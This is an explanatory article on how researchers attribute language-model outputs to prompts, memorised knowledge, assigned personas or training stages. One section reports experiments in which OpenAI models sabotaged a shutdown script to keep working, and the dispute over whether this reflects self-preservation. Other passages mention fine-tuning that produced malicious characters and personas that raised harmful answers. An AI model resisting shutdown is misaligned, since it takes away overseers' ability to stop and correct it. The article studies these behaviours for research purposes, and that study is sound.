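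Such repetition is common in real documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that about 20% of the questions in a benchmark of long documents relied on a fact that also appeared outside the passage marked as its source. In financial reports the share was about half. The researchers then tested four models on questions they had answered correctly when the input contained a copy of the fact. When the researchers hid only the marked passage, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct, compared with 20% to 53% when they hid every copy they knew of. These tests used only 25 to 32 questions per model, but the drop was large in all four. ContextCite, which they ran on one of the models, ranked the marked passage about third on average when it was the only source, but 13th when there was a copy.

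When a prompt repeats a fact, deleting every copy at once shows whether the answer depends on that fact, but not which copy the model used.

### Prompts that no longer make sense

Deletion can also change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. Random masks delete about half the sentences, which may leave text unlike anything the model was trained on. The answer may then change because the text is broken rather than because a particular fact is missing.

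One control is to remove an equal amount of unrelated text. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, hiding random lines changed between 3.7% and 10.1% of answers, far fewer than hiding every copy of a fact did. Another is to replace the passage with a neutral one of the same length, which keeps the prompt readable, but the result then depends on the replacement. For an important finding, it's best to rewrite the whole prompt so that it reads naturally without the passage and test again.

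### The dispute over shutdown

Prompt experiments were central to a dispute about whether AI models resist being turned off. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut down their machine. Some models, most notably OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown script and kept working.

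In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda recreated the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
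| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the resistance came from ambiguous instructions and that this test provides little evidence of a drive to survive. They counted any action other than immediately asking for the next problem as a failure, even looking at a file, so the 7% figure doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs.

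Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade reported in 2025 that o4-mini sabotaged the shutdown in 23.4% of about 1,000 runs, even though the system prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. This figure covers only sabotage and appears in a replication published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. Palisade also tried clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it. Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own version of the test, but it worked less well than their own wording.

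In BlueDot's replication, a course participant ran Palisade's code on o4-mini and found sabotage in 15 of 100 runs. A gap this large from Palisade's rate of 23.4% would occur by chance only about one time in 20. With instructions modeled on Google DeepMind's, the participant found no sabotage in 100 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

Both groups think the models were mainly trying to finish the task, but they disagree about how much the clearer instructions explain. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that the models may recognize that shutdown would keep them from their goal, but give more weight to an explicit order. This objection is reasonable because an instruction can suppress a behavior even if leaving the instruction out didn't cause it, as a ban on the phrase in the bank's system prompt would. The new instructions also changed two things at once,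 because they told the model to keep requesting problems and to put shutdown first.

The last condition in the table is better evidence about the cause, because it removes the conflict without adding an order. It shows that the resistance depended on having unfinished work. It doesn't explain why Gemini still failed to comply immediately in 16% of runs after being told to allow a shutdown. Part of the explanation is its training, which changes to the prompt can't isolate. Investigators who try enough wordings can probably find one that removes or produces almost any behavior, so it matters how many they tried.

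### Asking the model for its reasons

A model's explanation of its answer is also generated text and may not describe what produced the answer. Rajamanoharan and Nanda used Gemini's written reasoning for ideas about what to test. The reasoning often mentioned completing the task or saving progress, so they changed the instructions to see whether this affected Gemini's behavior.

A model's explanation of a decision can help predict what it will decide in similar cases. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted what each model would decide in a similar case. They made 11% to 37% fewer errors when they saw the explanation, and a model's own explanation helped more than one written by another model. But 5% to 15% of explanations were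 so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

Training may not easily teach a model to explain what influenced its answers. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models struggled to put into words the factors they had correctly identified as influential.

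An investigator can test a model's explanation of its answer like any other guess about the prompt. If the bank's assistant attributes its sympathy to the ruined holiday, she can delete the holiday from the prompt and count how many replies are still sympathetic. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran a similar test on small open models. The models chose between short profiles, for example to find the film whose director died later, and named a fact as missing from a profile they had rejected. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained that fact.

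When the profile did lack the fact, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it, or an unrelated sentence of similar length. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B had rejected a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. It switched to that film after Rastogi added a date of death, but not after the unrelated sentence. Across 387 cases from three models, those where only the missing fact made the model switch to the edited profile were 3.6 times as common as those where only the unrelated sentence did. The difference was not statistically reliable with three other models, or when the original three had six options instead of four. With six options, even the unrelated sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected profile than to a profile the model hadn't mentioned.

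## Telling supplied text apart from what the model already knew

Deleting a passage from the prompt is a poor test of whether the model used it if the model learned the same information in training. Suppose the bank's assistant tells a customer that her daily withdrawal limit is $500, and a help page in its prompt gives that figure. If the page was on the public web for years, the pretraining corpus may include it. The figure may then also be in the model's parametric memory (what it can produce from its weights alone), which the investigator can't delete. The assistant may therefore still answer correctly without the page, even if it relied on the page when it was there.

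A citation doesn't show that the model took its answer from the supplied text either. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives an example from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. In the example, a model already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a document that agrees. The citation looks the same as one from a model that took the answer from the document.

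### Changing the fact

Researchers usually separate the two sources by making them conflict, an approach formalized in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). The investigator asks the same question without the document, then with it, then with a version in which she has changed the fact, in the bank's case from $500 to $700.

| Supplied text | Answer | What it suggests |
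|---|---|---|
| None | $500 | The model can produce the figure from memory |
| Original page | $500 | Either source could explain the answer |
| Page changed to $700 | $700 | The model followed the page |
| Page changed to $700 | $500 | The model answered from memory |
| Page changed to $700 | Both figures or neither | Undetermined |

If the assistant can give the figure with the page but not without it, the page is almost certainly the source, and testing the changed version adds little evidence. The test requires only control over the document, not access to the weights, so the bank can run it on its own help pages.

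In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran the test on six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They changed dates and other numbers in the passages retrieved for 800 questions. Among answers that could be classified, the share from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still included a citation.

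In about a quarter of its cases, the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, gave the changed value along with the one it had learned in training and a note that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as following the document, which gives the model a memory rate of 13.3%. Leaving them out would raise the rate to 20%.

The result also depends on how the investigator changes the fact. Qwen2.5 7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, and 16.3% of the time when they moved them by 120 to 200 years, perhaps because the false dates were less believable. An early version of their test changed the text of passages but not the titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029. A model that took the correct year from the title then appeared to be answering from memory, which roughly doubled the measured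 rates.

Each question should go into a new conversation, because an earlier answer can affect the next one. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put false statements before 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed them 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Telling five models to use their own knowledge lowered the rate more, to between 6% and 71%.

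The run with the original document is a necessary control. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) copied four words from a model's answer into another retrieved passage to see whether the model would cite that passage instead. On one set of questions, the citation moved in 14% of cases, although the passage that supported the answer was still there. In another version of the experiment, they added the words to passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model had cited all of these passages before the change, and it cited them 79% to 90% of the time afterward. Without the original run, that rate could be mistaken for a strong effect of the added words.

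### What a false document leaves open

If the assistant answers $700, the investigator knows that it can take the figure from the page, but not whether it did so when the page gave the correct figure. A model might answer from memory when the document matches what it learned in training, and use the document only when the two conflict.

Models often fail to give an answer they know after reading a false one. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) asked models questions without supplied facts and then with four kinds of supplied facts: correct, missing a necessary fact, false, and a mix of correct and false. On questions the models answered correctly on their own, Qwen3.5 35B gave the correct answer only 8.2% of the time after reading the false facts, and Llama 3.1 8B only 12.0%. Llama declined to answer more often than it repeated the false fact, so a model that stops giving its remembered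 answer hasn't necessarily accepted the document's.

Another approach is to replace real names and events with imaginary ones, as *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) recommends. For example, "Bigos is a stew" becomes "Zorg is a stew," so that the model's memory neither supports nor contradicts the text.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 Wikipedia introductions to famous subjects, such as the Apollo program, and on ten fictitious versions of each. They wrote 12 questions for each introduction. The fictitious versions changed the names, dates and numbers but kept the structure and the reasoning that each question required. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document, all nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. The largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 percentage points.

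When the models got a fictitious question wrong, they rarely gave the answer from the real document. A test that checks only for remembered answers would therefore have missed most of the effect. Familiarity with the subject seems to help a model work through a true document even when it doesn't recall the answer. Part of the drop may also come from the invented names, which could be harder to track because they are unusual.

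### What decides between memory and context

Early research suggested that models rely more on memory for facts they have seen more often. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave Pythia models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London," followed by a question about Poland's capital. Pythia's pretraining corpus is public, so they could count how often each country and city appeared in it. The more often a country appeared, the more likely the models were to give its real capital. Larger models also relied more on memory.

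In September 2026, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated the experiment in *Memory vs. Context?* with 31 models, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They used 47,299 prompts about capitals and added five other kinds of facts, such as who wrote a book or who founded a company. They also varied the wording and the text around the false statement.

| Factor | Effect |
|---|---|
| Model size | Larger models gave more remembered answers overall (rank correlation 0.53) |
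| How common the country's name is | Clear increase in remembered answers in 17 of 31 models, but none in Qwen3 14B or 32B |
| Post-training | Remembered answers fell by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and rose by 20.9 in Ministral 3 Instruct |
| Wording of the question | Changed the share of remembered answers by up to 95 points in one model |
| A fluent passage supporting the false claim | More answers from the prompt in all 31 models, with a median rise of 19 points |
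| Unrelated text between the claim and the question | Answers from the prompt rose by 64 points in Pythia 2.8B and fell by 39 in the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 base model |

Because wording affects the result, it is risky to say that a model generally relies on its memory or on its documents. Qwen3 14B never favored the real capital in the usual question-and-answer format, but did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country. Fouilhé and colleagues gave all the models plain text without the chat format, so the exact rates may not apply to finished assistants.

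Their results also show why the question should first be asked without a document. After reading a false statement about who wrote a book, some small models never gave the author from memory, but they couldn't name the author without the statement either, so they had no memory to override. A model may also give an answer that matches the prompt while understanding little of it. The smallest Pythia model favored the false capital in 96% of cases after statements of the form "is London" and in 97% after statements of the form "is not London". For the largest, the share fell from 51% to 9%.

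The kind of question also affects how often a model keeps its remembered answer. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in ten languages. When given contrary evidence, the models kept a correct remembered answer 13.4% of the time on questions about single facts and 28.4% of the time on questions that required more reasoning.

Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers from the prompt or from memory. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick identified attention heads that favored remembered capitals and others that favored the city in the prompt. By reversing and weakening the output of one "memory head" in Pythia 1.4B, they raised the share of answers from the prompt from 26% to 86%. The head seemed to specialize in geography, and the same change didn't work on a broader set of facts, where answers from the prompt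 and from memory both became less common.

Later work found that heads can switch roles, so a head's label is not enough to identify the source of an answer. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) ranked the heads in a small Gemma model by their influence when a single sentence contradicted its memory. Two of the top four had the opposite effect when the same false claim appeared in a coherent paragraph. Combining interventions didn't reliably help. Switching off the three most useful components raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but switching off ten raised it only to 0.14.

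*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) examined how models respond to a claim's authority. Qwen2.5 7B usually accepted that grass was "definitely purple" but rarely accepted the same claim as an "unverified rumor". The researchers found a direction in the model's internal states that distinguished the two wordings, then swapped the values along it between matching prompts. They report that this closed 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. Each figure is the sum of the effects on both prompts, so a single swap closed about half as much on average.

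In another experiment, with facts about countries and US states, the researchers could read a claim's authority from the model's internal states almost perfectly. Yet changing that information at any single layer barely affected the answers. Information that can be detected inside a model may therefore have little effect on what the model writes.

### Comparing internal states with and without the document

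When the document and the model's memory agree, the answer alone can't reveal which one the model used. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for a difference inside the model. Their method requires access to the weights and has four steps:

1. Have the model continue a text with a passage in the prompt, and again without it.
2. At selected layers, record the internal state at the last token in both runs.
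3. Subtract one state from the other and reduce the difference to a single number, using the formula below.
4. Train a simple classifier on these numbers, together with measures of how the two outputs differ, to predict whether the passage was in the pretraining data.

shift at layer ℓ = (hℓ with passage − hℓ without passage) · vℓ

Here h is the internal state and v is the direction along which the differences vary most across a sample of 100 passages.

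The main test used 250 short Wikipedia passages for each of nine models. Yu, Xing and colleagues treated passages from before March 2017 as familiar and passages from after February 2018 as new. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen familiar passage a higher score than a randomly chosen new one. Guessing gives 0.5. The method scored between 0.71 and 0.95, with an average of 0.84, while the best methods based on the probability of the passage's text scored 0.55 to 0.60. Removing the output measures barely changed the average score, so nearly all the useful information came from the internal states.

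The method still worked when the old and new passages covered similar topics, and it scored 0.84 to 0.97 on a set of books. It did no better than guessing on MIMIR, another test based on Wikipedia. The researchers attribute this to how MIMIR separates familiar text from new text. The score also depends on which layers the method uses. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.78 with 12 layers and 0.96 with all 32.

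These models also came out years after 2018, so their training data may include many of the supposedly new passages. The classifier could then be detecting an article's age rather than whether the model had seen it.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind wouldn't identify the source of an answer. A model can draw its answer from the supplied document even if that document is familiar, and it can recall facts from other sources when given a new one. Yu, Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which measures average differences between groups of passages, "does not certify which source governed any individual generation."

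Abbas and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to predict the results of their changed-document test. Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages gave an average AUC of 0.79. ContextCite, the random-deletion method, scored 0.51 on the only model they tried it with. But the comparison mainly showed whether the model already knew the number. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the number without any passages in 220 cases, and in 191 of those it still followed the changed passage. Across those 220 cases, the comparison's AUC fell to 0.65.

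For the $500 answer, the investigator can establish that the assistant had already learned the limit and that it follows the help page when the page contradicts what it had learned. Finding the page in the pretraining corpus would help explain how the assistant learned the limit, but wouldn't show whether it used that knowledge in its reply to the customer.

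## Separating an assigned persona from trained character

A bank's assistant may say "Your feelings are valid" because of its persona, the character that a model expresses. The bank can assign a persona with one line in the system prompt, such as "You are a warm and caring assistant." ChatGPT also offers personas as a setting, including one called Nerdy. Fine-tuning can produce the same character without any instruction. If a transcript leaves out the system prompt, an assigned persona and a trained character can look identical.

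The same text can be used to assign a persona in a prompt and to train a character into a model. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) described 11 characters in short lists of first-person statements. One character, "loving", validates the user's feelings. They gave each list to a large model as a system prompt, then used preference training to make smaller models answer the same way without the prompt. The smaller models then wrote about themselves in character, and the researchers trained them further on those texts.

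### Testing with and without a persona

To separate the two sources, an investigator can ask the same questions many times under four conditions.

| Condition | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | No instruction about character | The model's default character |
| Assigned persona, in several wordings | "You are warm and caring"; "You respond with empathy" | The persona's effect, and how much depends on its wording |
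| Opposed persona | "You are brisk and businesslike" | Whether the trait survives a contrary instruction |
| The same personas on the base model | A story about a warm bank clerk | Whether the model could express the character before post-training |

If the model expresses sympathy both with no persona and under the opposed persona, the sympathy probably comes from training or from the customer's message. To separate these two sources, some of the questions should come from customers who aren't upset. If the sympathy disappears under the opposed persona, it may still come from training, because an instruction can suppress a trained habit.

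A model's trained identity often remains apparent when it is assigned a persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from. It answered that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. The length of the prompt needed to maintain a persona can also indicate whether fine-tuning contributes to it. *Point of Order*, a 2025 paper on simulating civic debates, reports that fine-tuned models stayed in character with simplified system prompts, while models without that fine-tuning needed detailed ones.

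Base models need different prompts because they don't reliably follow instructions. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) replaced the system prompt with a description of a man called Alex, and the user's question with one about what Alex would do. This can show that a base model can express a character, but how often it does so isn't directly comparable with an assistant's rate, because both the model and the prompt format differ.

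Maiya and colleagues measured a model's default character from its choices between traits rather than its descriptions of itself. They named two traits in the system prompt, told the model to adopt one without saying which, and had another model guess from the answer which trait the model had chosen. They ranked about 150 traits by how often the model chose them across 25,000 answers. The rankings of three models correlated at 0.44 on average before character training and at 0.87 after training towards the same characters. Anyone who controls the system prompt can run this test.

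### How far persona prompts move answers

Early results, such as those in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024), suggested that personas had little effect. Hu and Collier gave models details such as the age, gender and attitudes of people who had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, and asked the models to predict each person's rating. The details improved the predictions modestly overall. They explained at most 10.6% of the variance in the people's own ratings, so even a perfect imitation of the raters would have gained little from them. Because that figure describes human raters, it doesn't limit how much a persona can change a model's behavior.

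More extreme personas have much larger effects. Lu and colleagues asked three models harmful questions, and 0.5% to 4.5% of the answers were harmful. When a system prompt assigned a character likely to comply, such as an eco-extremist who promotes violence, the share rose to between 65.3% and 88.5%. The ADHD experiment also showed that the size of a persona effect depends on how different the personas are.

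Even personas that mean almost the same thing can produce different answers. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models ten questions from an international values survey. They used 30 system prompts, each combining a neutral, friendly or combative tone with one of ten personas, such as "an average human being" or "a typical person". They placed the models on a map that researchers use to compare countries' values. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by at most 0.11.

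For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad compared this instability with the differences between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across random draws + spread across prompts) / spread across models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 usable cases. In those cases, an investigator who tries only one wording could easily mistake its effect for a difference in trained character. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rating of whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings, although the researchers couldn't measure how much of this was random. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer that question under all 30 prompts, including the combative ones, which suggests that the refusal comes from its training.

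### Persona vectors

With access to the weights, an investigator can also look for a persona in the model's internal states. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2025, called persona vectors. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Write system prompts that ask for a trait and others that ask for its opposite. The usual setup combines five phrasings of each with 20 questions.
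2. Generate answers under both kinds of prompt. Have another model score them, and keep the coherent ones that show the intended character.
3. At one layer, average the residual stream over the tokens of each answer, then over all the answers in each group. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector, v.
4. For any new answer with average state h, calculate how far it lies along v. This number is its projection.

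v = mean h (trait) − mean h (opposite)

projection = h · v / ‖v‖

To check that the vector affects behavior, researchers add a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model writes. This is called steering, and it should strengthen the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies the method to 53 traits. Researchers also use the vectors to flag training examples that might instill a trait.

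The projection puts the effects of prompts and fine-tuning on one scale. Suppose the bank assistant's answers have an average projection on a warmth vector of 1.0 with neither the persona prompt nor the warm fine-tuning, 4.0 with only the prompt, 3.0 with only the fine-tuning, and 4.5 with both. The prompt then adds 3.0 to the original model's projection but only 1.5 to the fine-tuned model's. As with the rates in the earlier example, the effect of the prompt depends on the fine-tuning, so the total increase doesn't divide neatly into a share for each.

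*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports Chen and colleagues' main evidence for a common scale, which is that system prompts, examples in the prompt and training data could all shift a model along the same vectors, for traits including evil and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). *Personality Vector* (2025) compares a model prompted to have a personality with one fine-tuned to have it, and finds that their internal states have a cosine similarity above 0.90 at every layer, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The high similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because two versions of one model reading the same question will have similar states anyway.

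Fine-tuning can also change a model's internal states much more than prompting does. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) compares six specialized versions of a model, made either by prompting or by fine-tuning. The internal states of the fine-tuned versions were 1.4 to 6.8 times further apart than those of the prompted versions.

A conversation can shift a model's persona even if nobody assigns one. Lu and colleagues had models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the average state across the roles from the average state of the default assistant. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Coding questions kept models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the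 variance in where the next answer fell along the axis. The bank customer's distress could therefore change the assistant's character as well as the topic of its answers.

### What a projection doesn't prove

To find the cause of a high projection, the investigator still has to compare answers with and without the prompt, and before and after the fine-tuning.

The projection doesn't guarantee the behavior either. Lu and colleagues asked models to play a role and then asked them a harmful question. The projection during the role-play correlated at only 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers that followed. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

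A vector may also mix several traits, since it captures whatever differed between the two groups of answers. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) finds signs that persona vectors partly overlap with a model's tendency to refuse requests. A warmth vector might similarly reflect longer answers or more apologies.

A vector that successfully steers a trait may not be the only direction that does. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' earliest vectors steered the finished model even though their cosine similarity with the final vectors was only about 0.3. Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction that represents a concept, so a vector from the original model may measure something different in the fine-tuned one.

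### Playing a character or keeping it

If an assigned persona and a trained character produce the same words, an investigator can test how firmly the model holds to those words. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) trained two models on everyday scenarios with four possible reactions. One set of 1,000 examples rewarded depressive choices and another paranoid ones. The models learned only to output the number of the chosen reaction, but their language changed too. After "I feel", the most likely next word was "grateful" for a Llama model trained on healthy choices and "tired" for the depressive version. The paranoid version gave threatening interpretations of ambiguous events an average probability of 89%, compared with 18% for the healthy one.

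Milano and Marocco then told Qwen2.5 14B, without the special training, to "act paranoid". The model mixed paranoid statements with reminders that it was an AI and advice to seek help. The fine-tuned version gave no such disclaimers and invented details about a hostile boss and friends spreading rumors. Milano and Marocco give examples of this difference but don't report how often it occurred. The prompted model had also been through ordinary post-training, which probably taught it the disclaimers, and a more detailed prompt might have removed them.

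In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran a more careful comparison with 15 historical personas, including Darwin. A system prompt was enough to make Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time. The researchers then inserted into the model's reply a false claim that the character would have believed, and challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

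They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal states to separate true statements from false ones. They scaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score for false claims | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 example answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
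| Maiya and colleagues' character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Models that only had a prompt stood by the claims even less often than those trained on example answers. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always produce a deeper character than prompting, and the kind of training matters. The last row isn't exactly comparable because it uses different false claims, such as denials of historical atrocities. The first two kinds of model also had a persona prompt during the tests, so their results combine the effects of prompt and training.

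The probe may measure how plausible a statement seems to the model rather than whether the model treats it as true. Its scores correlated at only 0.21 with whether the model stood by a claim. The challenge requires no access to the weights. Maiya and colleagues likewise found that trained characters persisted better than prompted ones under attempts to break the role-play.

### The persona selection view

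Marks and colleagues at Anthropic suggest why prompts and fine-tuning can have such similar effects. A model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining in order to predict text written by and about many kinds of people. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this view, a system prompt and a set of training examples are both evidence about which character is speaking.

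The view can explain why models fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws sometimes express a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly inserts such flaws is more likely to be malicious, so the training favors a malicious character. If the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, the same answers suggest only obedience, and the models don't express a wish to harm people.

Studies of base models also provide evidence. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from two finished assistants and used it to steer their base models or close relatives. The steered models more often completed "My job is to" with supportive professions such as therapist and consultant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted working persona vectors from OLMo 3 7B within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the model after all of its post-training. The humor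 vector was an exception and barely worked even at the end of pretraining. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes detect emotion in text equally well in base models and finished assistants.

The evidence from Moskvoretskii and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". It covers four traits in two families of models, and they found each trait's vector by prompting the model to show that trait. A base model that can write both a warm clerk and a brisk one has no settled character. Pretraining gave it the ability to write both, but fine-tuning may determine which one it usually writes.

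Marks and colleagues discuss some evidence against the strictest version of their view. Some features in finished assistants, under 1% in one study, don't appear in the base model, and many of these relate to refusals or questions about the model's emotions. Features that come from pretraining may also be easier to recognize, which would make them seem more dominant than they are.

In another test, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's unfinished message about a coin toss. The message said that the assistant would solve a probability puzzle if the coin landed heads and write a program for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while across similar tests its base model usually gave the two about equal probability. Since the model was completing the user's message, post-training had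 changed more than how it writes the Assistant's replies. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, but they also consider whether the model has acquired preferences of its own.

The persona selection view may become less accurate as companies do more reinforcement learning, which can teach behavior that no character in the pretraining data showed. A reader raised this concern in a discussion of *the persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong. Marks and colleagues share it, though they saw no clear drop in the view's accuracy during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

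The bank can test this view. If the warm fine-tuning selected a counselor-like character, the assistant should also show counselors' habits that were absent from the fine-tuning examples, such as asking how long the customer has felt this way, and it should show them even in conversations unlike those examples. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that the rate at which a fine-tuned persona appears on familiar kinds of prompts often predicts its rate on unfamiliar ones, but the relationship changes with how deep in the network the fine-tuning acts.

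## Comparing checkpoints and swapping fine-tuning data

If a developer has published checkpoints from each stage of training, an investigator can see when a behavior appeared. She sends the same questions to the base model and every later checkpoint, collects many replies from each, and looks for the stage where how often the behavior occurs changes. For the bank, she would count how often each checkpoint writes "Your feelings are valid" to the same upset customers.

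*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applies this test to a model's ability to notice when researchers have tampered with its internal states. The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as bread, to the residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. As a control, they asked the same question without adding a vector. Before fine-tuning and after supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3.1 32B often claimed to detect a thought whether or not one had been injected. After preference training, the false alarms fell to about zero, and the model still detected some of the injections.

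Comparing two checkpoints can show which training stage changed a behavior, but not what in that stage caused the change. To find out, the researchers repeated the preference training with adapters and 5,000 pairs of answers. The detection rate then exceeded the false-alarm rate by 14.4 percentage points. When they trained on only the better answer from each pair, the detection rate was 13.5 points below the false-alarm rate. The ability remained when they removed any one subject from the data. It seems to come from contrasting better answers with worse ones, so a search for responsible documents would probably have missed the cause.

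### When the base model doesn't answer

The test is harder to interpret if one of the checkpoints rarely behaves like an assistant, as with OLMo 3 7B before mid-training. A base model that never writes the bank's phrase may have no tendency to use it, or it may be continuing the customer's complaint like a forum post instead of answering it.

The chat format adds to the problem because base models may never have seen its special markers. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produced gibberish in response to chat-formatted prompts. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) measured how often models abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a misleading cue, and the choice of format changed the conclusion. In chat format, four of the six base models almost never answered correctly, and fine-tuning seemed to make four models abandon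 correct answers more often. In plain text, fine-tuning significantly reduced the behavior in four of the six models, although it raised the rate in OLMo 2 from 33% to 43%.

One remedy is prefilling, or writing the start of the model's answer. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a study of opinion surveys, ends the base model's prompt with "My choice is Letter:". The researchers chose the opening that put the most probability on valid answers, without checking which one gave the most humanlike results. This precaution matters because an opening can produce the behavior under study. If the bank's investigator prefills "I'm so sorry to hear that", almost any base model will respond sympathetically.

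Another remedy is to score only the usable answers. At the rates Rosser and Lee measured for OLMo 3 7B, collecting 100 of them would take about 17,000 completions before mid-training and about 700 after it. The usable answers may also be unrepresentative. For example, if the base model answers mainly when imitating a counseling website, those answers will be unusually sympathetic.

The most common remedy is a few-shot prompt, which shows the model some worked examples before the question. The examples need to be neutral, since a base model will copy their tone as well as their format. According to *InfiX-V1* (2026), even a trailing space can affect a base model's score.

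Whichever remedy the investigator chooses, she should also run the finished assistant in the same format to measure how much the format alone affects the results. Sometimes the effect is small. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), adding examples changed how often post-trained models preferred one response to another by at most 4 points. But in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), adding results from base models changed 319 of the study's verdicts, while adding results from post-trained models run in the base models' format changed 430.

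A base model may also favor one answer regardless of the question. *Represented but misread* (2026) asks models whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Reversing the order of the two options shifted the OLMo 2 7B base model's preference for one answer by 3.11 standard units, but its ability to tell the texts apart by only 0.29. Questions whose correct answer is "no", like the control in the introspection experiment, help separate a preference for one answer from an ability to answer correctly.

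### Swapping the fine-tuning data

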